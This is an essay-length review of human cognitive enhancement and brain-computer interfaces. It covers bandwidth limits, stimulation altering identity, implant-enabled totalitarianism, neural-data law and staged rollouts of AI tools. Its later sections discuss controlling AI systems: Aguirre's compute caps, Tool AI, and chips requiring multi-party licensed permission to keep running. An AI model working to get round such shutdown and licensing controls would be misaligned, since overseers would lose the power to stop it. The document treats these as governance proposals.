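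Paul's solution is to decide partly on the basis of revelation, meaning whether one wants to find out what the new life is like. *Choosing to be changed* objects that this overlooks moral reasons and a person's practical identity, roughly the commitments that make her who she is. A mother can refuse an enhancement that would probably make her stop loving her children, even if she is curious about it and would be pleased afterwards. Such commitments are a good reason to refuse a known loss, but they help less with the first enhancements of a new kind, because nobody knows which commitments those enhancements would weaken.

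Other people can see whether enhanced people keep their promises, obey the courts and leave office after losing an election, without knowing what enhancement feels like. These tests don't depend on an enhanced person's own view of how she has changed, though a clever person could behave well until she had enough power to stop doing so.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar argued against radical enhancement in *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014). He accepts moderate improvements but opposes taking people far beyond what any human can now do, because they could lose interest in much of what gives their present lives value. For example, a woman who plays in an amateur string quartet might come to find the music childish and her friends dull. She might be glad to have left them behind, but her later satisfaction doesn't give her a good reason to want the enhancement now.

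One reply is that children already go through something similar. A six-year-old may love a game that she will find boring at thirty, but it would be wrong to stop her from growing up just so she keeps loving it. People can outgrow things without having been wrong to enjoy them, and they may gain pleasures they couldn't have understood before. The comparison is weaker for radical enhancement, because billions of adults have already grown up and can help a child through it, while the first radically enhanced people would have no one with that experience to help them.

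### What is known about intelligence and values

The evidence mostly comes from comparing people today, and it doesn't suggest that more intelligent people generally have worse values. Deary, Batty and Gale (2008), in *Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults*, studied 7,070 British people born in 1970. Those who scored higher on intelligence tests at age 10 tended to be less racist at 30, more supportive of working women and more trusting of democracy. Education explained part of the difference, and some people may just have learned which answers sounded respectable.

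In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos had people play repeated games with the same partner, in which they could cooperate or cheat. More intelligent groups eventually cooperated more, especially when cheating brought an immediate gain but a later loss. This is encouraging, but the more intelligent players may have been better at seeing what would benefit them, rather than kinder. Someone powerful enough to cheat without a later loss would not have that reason to cooperate.

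In the comments on kh's post, one person recalled a study suggesting that intelligent people are better at holding on to false views, but withdrew the point after learning that the study hadn't replicated. Another proposed checking whether more intelligent people's values change more unpredictably during puberty, but didn't know whether anyone had done so.

We can learn little from this about very large increases. Benson-Tilsen wants to create many people whose abilities are seven standard deviations above the average. He estimates that one person in a billion reaches six standard deviations and one in a trillion reaches seven. Among 8 billion people, we would expect about eight to reach six, and there is less than a 1 per cent chance that anyone reaches seven. If intelligence follows the usual bell curve, a sample the size of the British one would include only one or two people above 3.5.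 Any claim about the values of people at seven is therefore a guess based on people with much less ability.

Comparing different people also can't show what happens when one person becomes more intelligent. The cleverest children in the British study grew up with their abilities, whereas an enhanced adult would gain hers after forming friendships, habits and ambitions. The studies are even less informative about linking a person closely to an AI system, because much of the added intelligence would come from a machine whose tendencies no test of human intelligence has measured.

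## What a direct link between brain and computer would add

Most people who use AI to think use it through a screen. The screen slows them down, but it also lets them examine an answer before it affects them. A brain-computer interface could remove both the delay and the chance to examine the answer. Whether the interface would make people much more capable or much easier to control depends on what it can read and change in the brain.

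### How an implant works

Neurons signal mainly by firing brief electrical pulses called spikes. An EEG headset picks up only the combined activity of huge numbers of neurons, blurred by the scalp, fat and skull. To record single neurons, surgeons have to put electrodes into the brain. *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment*, a LessWrong post, lists the drawbacks of these implants as greater cost, greater risk, and that the body eventually rejects them.

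Suppose a paralysed woman wants to move a cursor. Researchers ask her to try to move her hand in various directions while the implant counts spikes. If $r_i$ is how fast neuron $i$ is firing, a simple decoder estimates the velocity she intends as a weighted sum:

$$v = \sum_i w_i r_i$$

A neuron that fires faster when she tries to move right gets a weight $w_i$ that pushes the cursor right. The researchers fit the weights to her recordings and have to refit them when the signals shift. Speech decoders replace the weighted sum with a neural network that estimates the sounds she is trying to make. A language model then picks the most likely words. It corrects many errors, but it can supply a likely word she didn't mean.

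Stimulation sends signals from a device into the nervous system. A pulse of current makes nearby neurons more or less likely to fire. Cochlear implants do this to the hearing nerve, and deep brain stimulation does it through electrodes far inside the brain, mostly to treat Parkinson's disease. Each electrode affects many neurons at once, so today's devices can cause a flash of light, a twitch or a change of mood, but they can't make someone think a particular sentence.

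### Restored abilities and missing enhancements

Implants can already give paralysed people back some of their ability to communicate. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) cite one implant that decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute and another that decoded attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute, about half the speed of an expert typist. Card and colleagues (2024) decoded the speech of a man with motor neurone disease at about 32 words a minute, getting 97.5 per cent of the words right from a vocabulary of 125,000.

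Several companies want to turn such experiments into products. The N1 implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink has 1,024 electrodes, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Brain-computer interface* (2023). The first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, got the implant in January 2024 and used it to play chess and video games. Most of the threads carrying the electrodes soon slipped out of place, and the company had to change its software to restore his control. By September 2025, 12 people had the implant. Synchron's device has only 16 electrodes, but doctors can insert it through a vein without opening the skull. Six American patients used it for a year without any device-related death or lasting disability. In March 2025, a Shanghai team implanted a device in a man who had lost all four limbs, and he learned to play computer games with it. Merge Labs, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam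 Altman, raised about $250 million in January 2026 to try to reach neurons with ultrasound and molecules instead of electrodes.

Restoring sight has gone less well. Zheng and Meister report that after decades of work on implants in the eye, every patient remains legally blind. The main companies have closed, leaving patients with abandoned hardware in their eyes.

None of these trials tested whether an implant makes a healthy person think better. The closest evidence is about memory, and it conflicts. In 2012 Suthana and colleagues stimulated a region near the hippocampus in seven epilepsy patients and found that they learned routes in a virtual city better. In 2016 Jacobs and colleagues tried similar stimulation in 49 epilepsy patients and found that it made their memory worse.

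A programme run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, reportedly used an EEG headset to help healthy analysts sort images about ten times faster with no loss of accuracy. The headset detected that an analyst had recognised something before she could press a button. It augmented the analysts' abilities without surgery, but the task was narrow.

### Musk's case for a faster link

Musk wants Neuralink to do much more than treat paralysis. In a 2016 interview quoted in *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment*, he said that people already have a digital extension of themselves, but that it has a "bandwidth issue", meaning the connection carries too little information per second. With a fast enough link, he argued, a person and an AI would become a single "symbiote". If anyone who wanted the link could have it, he said, nobody would need to fear an evil AI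 dictator, because "we are the AI collectively".

This argument works only if slow communication is what holds people back and if a faster link would leave them in control. The second assumption looks doubtful. Shulman, commenting on *We have to Upgrade*, pointed out that people would be unwise to let an advanced AI read from and write to their brains if they don't trust it. If they do trust it, an AI that is trying to help will understand them very well through speech. Either way, the link does little to make the AI trustworthy.

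The word "merge" is also vague. Altman once wrote that it might mean plugging electrodes into our brains or just becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* suggests a more modest use, in which brain recordings help AI developers learn what the people recorded value. That might work with headsets, but people would have to share unusually intimate data, and nobody yet knows how to recognise a value in a brain recording.

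### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister tested the assumption that slow communication is the problem. They reviewed nearly a century of measurements of how much information people take in or act on. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. An expert typist manages about two words a second, with five characters to a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so her rate is:

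$$2 \times 5 \times 1 = 10 \text{ bits per second}$$

People are about as slow when they only have to look as when they use their fingers, which suggests that their fingers aren't what limits them. A shuffled deck of cards can be in about $2^{226}$ different orders, so memorising one means taking in about 226 bits. The 2018 record holder took 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits a second. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors inspect a Rubik's cube and then solve it without seeing it. One record holder spent 5.5 seconds inspecting the cube and about 7 solving it. If hands were the bottleneck, solving it should have taken far longer than inspecting it.

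| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 |

The eyes and other senses, by contrast, gather about a billion bits a second, and Zheng and Meister can't explain why so little of this gets through. They call the feeling of having a much richer inner life than one can express "the Musk illusion". A person could think any of a thousand things in the next second, so it feels as though she could think them all at once. They predict that Musk would communicate with his computer through an implant at about 10 bits a second, and say he could use a telephone instead.

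*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls the number contested and puts the serial part of human thinking at tens of bits a second, which fits the bottom of the table better. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei considers the finding "airtight" for conscious tasks but says that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. The measure also depends on what counts as noise. It ignores how hard the typist hits the keys, which is reasonable, but someone listening to a friend say "I'm fine" may learn more from her tone than from the words.

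None of this supports the idea of a thousandfold gain. An implant that took someone from the typist's 10 bits a second to 50, which is above every rate in the table, would let her communicate five times as fast. If AI capability doubles every four months, a fivefold gain equals about nine months of AI progress. Even that overstates the benefit, because she doesn't spend all day communicating. If typing took up a fifth of her working time, an instantaneous link would make her only 1.25 times as fast overall.

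Shulman, who gave no measurements, also wrote that the bottleneck seemed to be human thinking speed rather than bandwidth. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that conscious thought seems to have a natural speed limit, which "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass".

The strongest reply is that all these measurements come from people using ordinary bodies. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that an unmeasured internal stream of plans or meanings could be faster, but doubts that it is faster by several orders of magnitude. Brains evolved to control muscles, and brain rhythms have much the same tempo across mammals even though brain volume varies several thousandfold.

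### Decoding a thought and meaning it

Jiang distinguishes three quantities that people tend to call bandwidth: how many signals the device can record, how much a computer can decode from them, and how much the person means to express. Adding electrodes increases the number of signals recorded and often the amount decoded. The amount the person means to express rises more slowly, because the brain also contains many words and actions that the person considers and rejects.

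In a 2025 experiment, Kunz and colleagues worked with four people who had implants in the part of the brain that controls movement. They could decode sentences the participants only imagined saying, with up to 74 per cent accuracy. The implants also picked up some inner speech that participants had not been asked to produce, such as numbers they silently counted. To prevent this, the researchers made the decoder ignore inner speech until the user thought of a password, which it recognised over 98 per cent of the time.

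A user can therefore keep control by confirming what the device sends, but confirming takes time. If a decoder proposes ten sentences a second and she needs one second to check each, she can send one sentence a second, however good the decoder becomes. She could go faster only by letting the device send sentences she hasn't checked, which would put her in the same position as the manager who has 14 seconds for each loan. The last part of the speed-up that Musk wants would come from automation.

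Uploading skills faces a different obstacle. Jiang gives the example of copying brain activity from one pianist to another. The copied pattern would have to suit the second pianist's hands, muscles, hearing and past practice, all of which differ from the first's. Stimulation might help her learn faster, but she would still have to practise. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write purely factual knowledge into a brain.

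Matt Angle, whose company Paradromics makes implants and so has an interest in the answer, accepts a limit of 10 to 50 bits a second. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he still argues for devices that carry much more data. A police camera, for example, needs a sharp picture to read a number plate that holds only a few characters. People also care about experience, not just output. A computer could describe the Grand Canyon to a blind visitor at 10 bits a second, and she might still want to see it. This is a good reason to build better implants for patients, but it doesn't support Musk's argument, because a richer view of the canyon wouldn't help anyone keep up with an AI.

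### A million connections

A device that added to the brain's own wiring might speed up thinking itself. Benson-Tilsen discusses connecting distant brain areas through electrodes, since long-range wiring takes up about half of the human brain and seems important for intelligence. He guesses that a major effect on problem-solving would require over a million connections, and says implants offer fewer than ten thousand. He is less hopeful about connecting a brain to a computer, because nobody knows how to program the computer to do something useful with the signals.

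His figure for present devices still holds for the N1. Going from its 1,024 electrodes to a million would take about ten doublings. In 2011 Stevenson and Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled roughly every seven years since the 1950s. At that pace, ten doublings would take about 70 years. Neuralink plans to go much faster, and in 2025 it announced a target of more than 25,000 channels per implant by 2028. Also in 2025, a team led from Columbia University described a thin chip with 65,536 electrodes, although it could record from only 1,024 at a time.

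Adding more electrodes wouldn't be enough. Benson-Tilsen notes that current electrodes kill more neurons than they record, which would be intolerable at a million connections. They also can't reproduce the two-way signalling between neurons, which may matter for learning. Linking two people's brains might take about a hundredth as many connections, so he thinks it is worth trying, but he isn't sure it would make the pair much better at hard problems than talking does.

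### What stimulation does to the self

An implant too crude to make someone cleverer may still be able to change how she feels. In 1999 doctors in Paris described a 65-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease and no history of depression. When they stimulated a point in her brain slightly away from the intended target, she became desperately sad within seconds and said she no longer wanted to live. The feeling disappeared less than two minutes after they stopped. A Dutch man who had brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder developed a passion for Johnny Cash's music, which faded whenever the stimulator was off.

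Stimulation can also change people's sense of agency. Desmurget and colleagues (2009) stimulated the brains of seven patients who were awake during surgery. At some sites, the current made patients want to move a limb, and a stronger current made them believe they had moved it when they hadn't. At other sites, it made them move without noticing. The patients couldn't tell from how the urge felt that a surgeon had caused it, though an urge to move an arm is very different from a political opinion.

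Nobody knows how often long-term treatment changes a person. In 2006 Schüpbach and colleagues interviewed 29 Parkinson's patients, and 19 said they felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves after the operation. Lewis and colleagues (2015) found that 6 of 27 patients, but 10 of 23 carers, thought the patient's personality had changed. If the carers were right, some patients didn't notice the change, which is a problem for the values test. But carers may also mistake the effects of the disease, a change of medication or the patient's increased activity for a change of personality.

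Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018) think ethicists have exaggerated the problem. They reviewed more than 1,500 articles and found many theoretical discussions of changes to personality and identity, but very few first-hand studies. With so few studies, we can't conclude that the changes are rare. We also can't use the rates in small groups of interviewed patients to estimate what share of all patients would change, let alone predict what would happen to healthy people.

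Losing a device can also be harmful. Gilbert and colleagues describe Rita Leggett, an Australian who had an implant that warned her of epileptic seizures. It only read her brain activity, but she came to feel that it was part of her. When its maker ran out of money, she had to have it removed against her wishes and grieved for it. She felt she had lost part of herself, which is different from losing a tool when a company withdraws a chatbot.

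### Whether implants could make a dictatorship permanent

Rafferty (2021) argues that brain-computer interfaces could make totalitarian rule last indefinitely. Dictators fear people who hide their disloyalty, such as officials who praise the leader in public and plot in private. Phone taps and cameras can't expose someone who never says what she thinks, but a device that read her attitudes could. A device that stimulated her brain could then punish her for disloyal thoughts, calm her anger or make her feel loyal.

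A regime with such devices would no longer have to fear a revolt or a palace coup, and nuclear weapons could protect it from invasion. George Orwell and the economist Bryan Caplan thought that a totalitarian state would be secure only if it covered the whole world, because its citizens might otherwise envy freer countries. Rafferty replies that envy wouldn't matter if the state could switch it off. The devices would also give ordinary dictators a strong reason to become totalitarian.

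Rafferty's last step is a ratchet. Democracies sometimes collapse, and dictatorships sometimes become democracies. If implants prevented only the second kind of change, free countries would disappear one by one. Let $a$ be the yearly chance that a free country falls and $b$ the yearly chance that an unfree one recovers. In the long run:

$$\text{share of countries that are free} = \frac{b}{a+b}$$

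With $a$ at 1 per cent and $b$ at 2 per cent, two-thirds of countries are free. If implants reduce $b$ to zero, that share eventually falls to zero, though 37 per cent of the countries that were free at the start would still be free after a century.

Rafferty had put rough numbers on an earlier version of the argument, for the next 100 years.

| Step | Cautious estimate | Less cautious estimate |
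|---|---|---|
| Suitable devices exist and become popular | 70% | 85% |
| Some government uses them to control its people | 30% | 70% |
| This kind of rule spreads across the world | 5% | 10% |
| It reaches practically everyone | 90% | 95% |
| It lasts as long as humanity does | 90% | 95% |
| All five | about 0.9% | about 5.4% |

For comparison, Caplan had guessed a 5 per cent chance of a lasting world totalitarian government over 1,000 years, or about 0.5 per cent a century.

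Some of the estimates behind the low total are very generous. The 70 per cent rests partly on the idea that controlling minds with implants should be easier than building AGI. It may well be harder, since researchers can run a new AI model thousands of times a day but can't experiment on living human brains like that. Rafferty also cites a survey in which 86 per cent of researchers expected interfaces for healthy users to reach the market soon, but these would include gaming headsets, which can't make anyone loyal.

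The last step, that the regime would last, is even bolder. A regime with a 90 per cent chance of surviving just 1,000 years could have only about a 1 in 9,500 chance of collapsing each year. Implants might stop citizens from rebelling, but the rulers could still quarrel over the succession, lose control of the software or decide to free everyone.

Expense and the time surgery takes would also make it hard to implant a whole population. If a country had 50 million adults and 1,000 surgical teams, each implanting ten people a day for 250 days a year, reaching everyone would take 20 years, not counting repairs. People would see it coming, and many would resist before they had implants. But a dictator could start with 100,000 officers and officials, which would take the same teams only ten working days. Those are the people most able to overthrow him, so expense and surgery protect them less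 than they protect ordinary citizens.

Reading a hidden opinion is also much harder than decoding a word someone is trying to say. Complex thoughts probably take a different form in each brain, so a decoder that works on one person may fail on another. In 2023 Tang and colleagues used a brain scanner to reconstruct the gist of stories that three people heard or imagined. Each decoder had to be trained on about 16 hours of scans of the person it was used on, and people could defeat it by counting or thinking about animals. Better devices might overcome these limits, but a dissident would still have good reason to sabotage the training.

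A dictator might not need brain implants. Phones, cameras and informers already reveal a great deal, and an AI system can read everyone's messages for much less than the price of brain surgery. If AI could replace soldiers and officials, he wouldn't have to know what they thought. Implants would be most useful to a regime that still depended on people it couldn't trust.

The ratchet could also favour democracy. If a device could reliably show whether someone was telling the truth, officers might prove that they would obey the constitution, and rival governments might prove that they were keeping a treaty on AI. If this cut the yearly chance of democratic collapse from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, about 90 per cent of free countries would still be free after a century, even if no dictatorship ever became free again. But citizens would have to accept that their government could require some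 people to have their minds inspected, and a later government might extend the requirement to everyone.

Rafferty doubts that export controls would work, because the devices don't need a rare material such as enriched uranium and a consumer product is easy to take apart and copy. One suggested defence is to disable the implants with an electromagnetic pulse. The pulse would also disable hospitals and any medical implants in range, so it could kill some of the people it was meant to free. A ban on non-medical implants, or a strong stigma against them, looks more practical, though Rafferty warns that governments often drop such protections in a crisis.

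### What the law protects

In November 2025, the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations' scientific and cultural agency, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which covers devices that read brain activity and devices that change it. It calls for explicit consent and strong protection of neural data, advises against non-medical use by children, and warns against using the technology to monitor workers' productivity. But it isn't binding, so it protects people only where governments turn it into law.

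Chile went further in 2021, when it amended its constitution to require special protection for brain activity and the information from it. In 2023, its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator who had bought one of its headsets. The ruling shows that a citizen can enforce the protection against a foreign company. But the headset only reads brain activity, so the court didn't have to decide what limits apply to a device that stimulates the brain. The amendment also leaves the detailed rules to ordinary legislation.

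In the United States, Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. Colorado's law protects neural data only when a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify someone. California's includes signals from nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, but excludes information that a company infers from non-neural data. An employer who inferred a worker's mood from her typing would therefore not be handling neural data under California's law, however accurate the inference was.

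These state laws mostly govern what companies do with data. They don't limit how a device may change a user's mood, require its maker to support it for life, or provide for patients if the maker goes bankrupt. Medical regulators check that an implant is safe and effective for the condition it treats, not whether a healthy user would endorse its effects after ten years. Privacy law also gives little protection against the government in Rafferty's scenario, which could repeal the law before ordering any implants.

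## Proposals to introduce augmentation in controlled stages

Neurotechnology laws mostly regulate devices that companies already sell. Several writers would rather control how quickly people become more capable and who goes first. In a staged rollout, a technology must pass a test before each wider or stronger release, so that society can discover harms while they affect only a few people. Most of the proposals concern genes, drugs or superintelligence and would need a lot of changes to apply to chatbots.

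### One moderate step per generation

Agar argued that people who became vastly more capable could lose interest in what now makes their lives valuable. Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, accepts this as an argument against sudden jumps, but thinks people could get just as far by small steps. Each generation would get a moderate enhancement, to the limit of current human ability or just past it. Once the new range of ability had become normal, the next generation could decide whether to extend it further. After enough steps, people would have abilities that seem radical by today's standards, although nobody would have gone through a radical change.

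Someone born late in this process would get all the earlier enhancements as well as the latest, which looks like the jump Brennan wants to avoid. He would therefore give some of the enhancements before birth or in infancy, and measure later changes against what the child is like at two or older. A baby has hardly any identity or values to lose, and adults on average remember nothing from before their third birthday. Enhancing her this early protects the child from losing a self she already has, but it leaves the biggest decisions about her mind to other people.

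Brennan wants the public to take part in the decision at every stage, and scientists to study the effects during the long gaps between stages. Society could give up the project at any time, and would have to stop if the only available step was radical. He allows an exception for people who fell behind because their community refused enhancement. They could catch up after an individual assessment like those some countries require for voluntary euthanasia. He admits that transhumanists, who want radical enhancement, will find this disappointing, since few of them would live to benefit.

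Giving up the project would only prevent further steps, because nobody could reverse an enhancement that a person received before birth. Society also seems likely to come to rely on enhancement during the generation-long gaps that Brennan hopes would prevent this, since 25 years is plenty of time for universities and employers to adjust to what people can do. Each generation would judge the next step using values that the previous step may have changed.

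He is writing about changing people rather than their tools, and his timetable would not work for AI. If AI capability doubled every four months, it would double 75 times in 25 years. At that rate, it would also be hard to combine small steps with long gaps between them. A company that released one model a year would give its users an eightfold jump each time. Releasing one every four months would reduce each jump to twofold but leave only four months to check the effects.

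### Stopping AI before enhancing anyone

Yudkowsky and Soares's conditions for enhancing researchers are that the researchers be visibly altruistic, that their intelligence increase slowly and that the institution be well designed. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they insist that a halt to frontier AI must come first. They don't think enhanced researchers could solve alignment during an arms race, even if today's AI helped biologists develop the enhancement. They would raise the researchers' intelligence only as far as designing a safe superintelligence required. They are very uncertain whether the plan would work, and recommend investing in other approaches too. They write that people who dislike the idea can still support the halt and argue later about whether to ban or subsidise enhancement.

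The conditions are reasonable but vague. Yudkowsky and Soares don't say how anyone would test for altruism, how slow is slow enough, or who would run the institution. These details matter because the researchers would be designing the most powerful technology in history. The plan also depends on a worldwide halt, which would probably be harder to achieve than any of the later steps.

### Building tools but not autonomous general systems

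The physicist Anthony Aguirre would put controls on AI systems rather than on their users. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and he thinks the combination poses the greatest dangers. He wants governments to bar such systems, at least until people know how to control them, and to encourage "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three properties. AlphaGo, for example, plays the board game Go superbly but does nothing else. A very capable system that answered questions on every subject would also count as Tool AI if it didn't act on its own.

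He would enforce this partly by limiting computation, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). No AI system could use more than $10^{27}$ FLOP in total, which was more than any had used when he wrote, or run faster than $10^{20}$ FLOP a second. Developers of systems with all three properties would be liable for any harm, even without proof of carelessness, while developers of weak, narrow or passive systems would face ordinary liability. Licences would also be tiered, with requirements ranging from simply notifying the regulator to providing a quantitative guarantee of safety before starting to build.

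Aguirre concedes that the computing limits would weaken with time. A study he cites found that the computation needed to reach a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that held for the most capable systems, a model built at the limit three years later could do what would once have required almost 16 times as much computation. He also admits that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous. Autonomy still lagged behind generality and capability when he wrote in March 2025, but it seems to have caught up a good deal since then, judging by the Anthropic model that ran a thousand subagents for eight days.

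If the plan worked, it would keep people involved in important work and slow the decline of their contribution to a negligible level as machines improve. It would do much less to prevent tools from harming their users. The chatbots that lowered students' exam results and the autocomplete that shifted people's opinions had very little autonomy, so they would probably get the lighter rules. Aguirre's licences depend on what a system can do, but a test of augmentation also has to measure how well users perform without the system.

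### Trials in phases

Medicine has long introduced risky treatments gradually. A company typically tries a new drug on a few dozen people to look for serious side effects, then on a few hundred to see whether it seems to work, and then on a larger group to compare it with existing treatment. Regulators keep watching for problems after they approve the drug.

*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) adapts this to medical AI. Developers first validate each of the system's skills separately. The hospital then runs the system on real cases without showing doctors its recommendations. Next, doctors use it in a trial while keeping the final say. After that, the hospital monitors it, with agreed triggers for suspending or retiring it. Before each new phase, the hospital needs acceptance criteria, named people in charge, a way to go back and a record of unresolved risks.

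The silent phase is good for finding faults in the AI, but it can't show how the AI affects doctors, because they don't see its output. The Polish endoscopists appeared to get worse at finding adenomas only after they had worked with AI. A hospital that used these phases would therefore also have to test how well its doctors perform without AI.

England is trying something close to a staged rollout of AI tutors. The Department for Education's *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools* (January 2026) sets out a plan for teachers and companies to design the tutors together, test them in secondary schools and make them available by the end of 2027. The government selected six companies in June, according to Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* (2026). Kenney's *DfE invites bids from AI tutoring pilot partners* reports a union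 survey of teachers in which 14 per cent supported the policy and 49 per cent opposed it.

Ministers weakened the AI tutoring plan by announcing the release date before the trials began. They also cited evidence that one-to-one tuition speeds up learning by about five months, but that evidence is about human tutors. Becky Francis, who runs the Education Endowment Foundation, said the evidence on AI tutoring is "in its infancy" (Chantler-Hicks, 2026, *DfE’s AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research*). If the trials go badly, the government will have to choose between acting on the results and keeping to the release date it promised.

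Better evidence may arrive in 2027. The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies* describes randomised trials in which pupils aged about 13 to 15 will study maths, biology or other science with or without AI. One trial will test pupils without AI one to two weeks after a revision session. Another will do so about three weeks after the lessons, and will also examine how well pupils judge when to hand a task to AI. These trials should show how AI affects learning of a particular topic, but they are too short to show how using it from age eleven to sixteen affects a child.

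### What a staged rollout would need

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose testing people regularly with the AI switched off. Let $Q_H$ be a person's unaided performance, $Q_A$ the AI's performance alone and $Q_{HA}$ their performance together. Two of the proposed measures are:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{Q_{HA} - \max(Q_H, Q_A)}{\max(Q_H, Q_A)} \qquad \text{drift} = \frac{Q_H(t_2) - Q_H(t_1)}{t_2 - t_1}$$

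The clinicians scored 85 per cent with an AI that scored 90 per cent alone, so their gain relative to the AI alone was about −6 per cent. The insurance worker's unaided accuracy fell from 70 to 50 per cent in two years, a drift of −10 percentage points a year. Di Santi and Florida propose seeking the best joint performance that keeps drift from falling below zero. They have tested this only in a computer simulation. Even with skill loss set to zero, the simulated human and AI together never outperformed the better of the two until the model was changed to let human skill add to the result.

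Requiring zero drift in every skill is too strict, but the rule makes sense for the skills people need to catch a tool's errors and to manage without its supplier. A comparison group is also necessary because people's scores can fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

The table combines ideas from several sources into one design for a new AI assistant. The parts labeled "synthesis" also combine ideas from different sources.

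| Requirement | What it could mean in practice | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Limited first group | Several hundred adult volunteers, chosen by lottery | Medical trials; the lottery is synthesis |
| Unaided performance | Regular tests without AI, compared with non-users | Di Santi and Florida; the comparison group is synthesis |
| Independence of judgement | The assistant sometimes gives a wrong answer on purpose, and testers count who accepts it | Synthesis, using Shaw and Nave's method |
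| Stability of values | Before starting, people record which changes in themselves they would reject, and outsiders check later | Synthesis |
| Threshold for the next stage | The results rule out a fall in unaided performance larger than an agreed limit | Advance criteria from *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems*; the rule is synthesis |
| Way to withdraw | Users regularly work without the tool, and can take their files elsewhere | The option to withdraw from Brennan; the details are synthesis |
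| Body that can stop it | An independent regulator whose permission the tool needs to keep running | Adapted from Aguirre |

Aguirre suggests designing AI chips to run only a licensed amount of computation before needing new permission. The regulator could then stop a system by withholding that permission. The chips could also require signatures from several bodies, for example any three out of five. Then no single official could switch off a tool that millions of people use to think, and a company would need three bodies to approve before it could keep a harmful tool running.

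The maker of a tool shouldn't decide whether it has passed a stage. Lucas (2026), in *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'*, reports on a government-backed pilot in England that examined education technology companies' claims about their products. Most of the claims were "impossible to substantiate".

### How many people, and for how long

Suppose that regulators want to detect a fall of 0.2 standard deviations in unaided performance. That would take someone from the middle of the range to a position where about 58 per cent of people do better. They want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of that size, and accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if the tool has no effect. If $d$ is the size of the fall in standard deviations, the number of people they need in each group is:

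$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} = \frac{15.68}{0.2^2} = 392$$

A trial with 392 users and 392 non-users is feasible. The Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter* describes a ten-week trial with 464 teachers in 108 schools. But the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, $d$, so small effects require much larger trials. One example would be an assistant that lowers unaided performance by 0.02 standard deviations a month.

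| Months of use | Total fall (standard deviations) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 39,200 |
| 3 | 0.06 | about 4,360 |
| 6 | 0.12 | about 1,090 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 392 |
| 24 | 0.48 | about 68 |

If regulators tested 392 people in each group after one month, they would have about a 6 per cent chance of finding a significant difference, hardly more than if the tool had no effect. They could therefore approve one stage after another while the harm built up.

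Whether a tool passes also depends on how the threshold is worded. Suppose that after ten months, users score 0.1 standard deviations below non-users. With 392 people in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.24 below to about 0.04 above. Because this result is compatible with no effect, the tool would pass under a rule that blocks it only if someone proves harm, but it would fail under one that requires the maker to rule out a fall of 0.2.

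*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter significance level for new claims about cause and effect, 0.5 per cent instead of 5 per cent. That is sensible for testing a company's claim that its tool makes people smarter. But someone trying to prove harm would need about 670 people in each group instead of 392, and a small trial would more often miss the harm.

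These figures assume that non-users stay away from AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) points out that, unlike most people in a drug trial, members of the comparison group can get the "treatment" at home. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it. If that happened here, and those people lost as much skill as the people assigned to use AI, the gap between the groups would shrink from 0.2 to 0.13. Regulators would then need about 930 people in each group. In the trial with 464 teachers, the comparison group could use other AI tools, so the trial measured the benefit of one tool over whatever else teachers were using.

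The decline may also not be steady. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) proposes that people keep most of their unaided ability until they have delegated a certain amount of work to AI, and then lose it quickly. This is a theory without data so far, but if it is right, a tool could pass a ten-month test and still do serious damage in the second year.

One remedy is to look for the habits that lead to a loss of skill. *Why we turn to AI systems* argues that governance should focus on whether a specific product feature works in a way known to cause harm, instead of waiting for proof that it has caused an illness. For example, regulators could count how many people catch an error that testers have planted. A test with about 290 people in each group would detect a drop from 80 to 70 per cent, which might appear within weeks. But this early sign could be misleading,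 because someone who checks less may still be able to do the work.

### What the stages would catch

Staging works best against skill loss. A trial can measure unaided performance directly, and an adult who has lost some skill can often practise and get it back. Such a trial is harder to run with children, who would spend years either going without a useful tool or risking not learning something before anyone knew the result.

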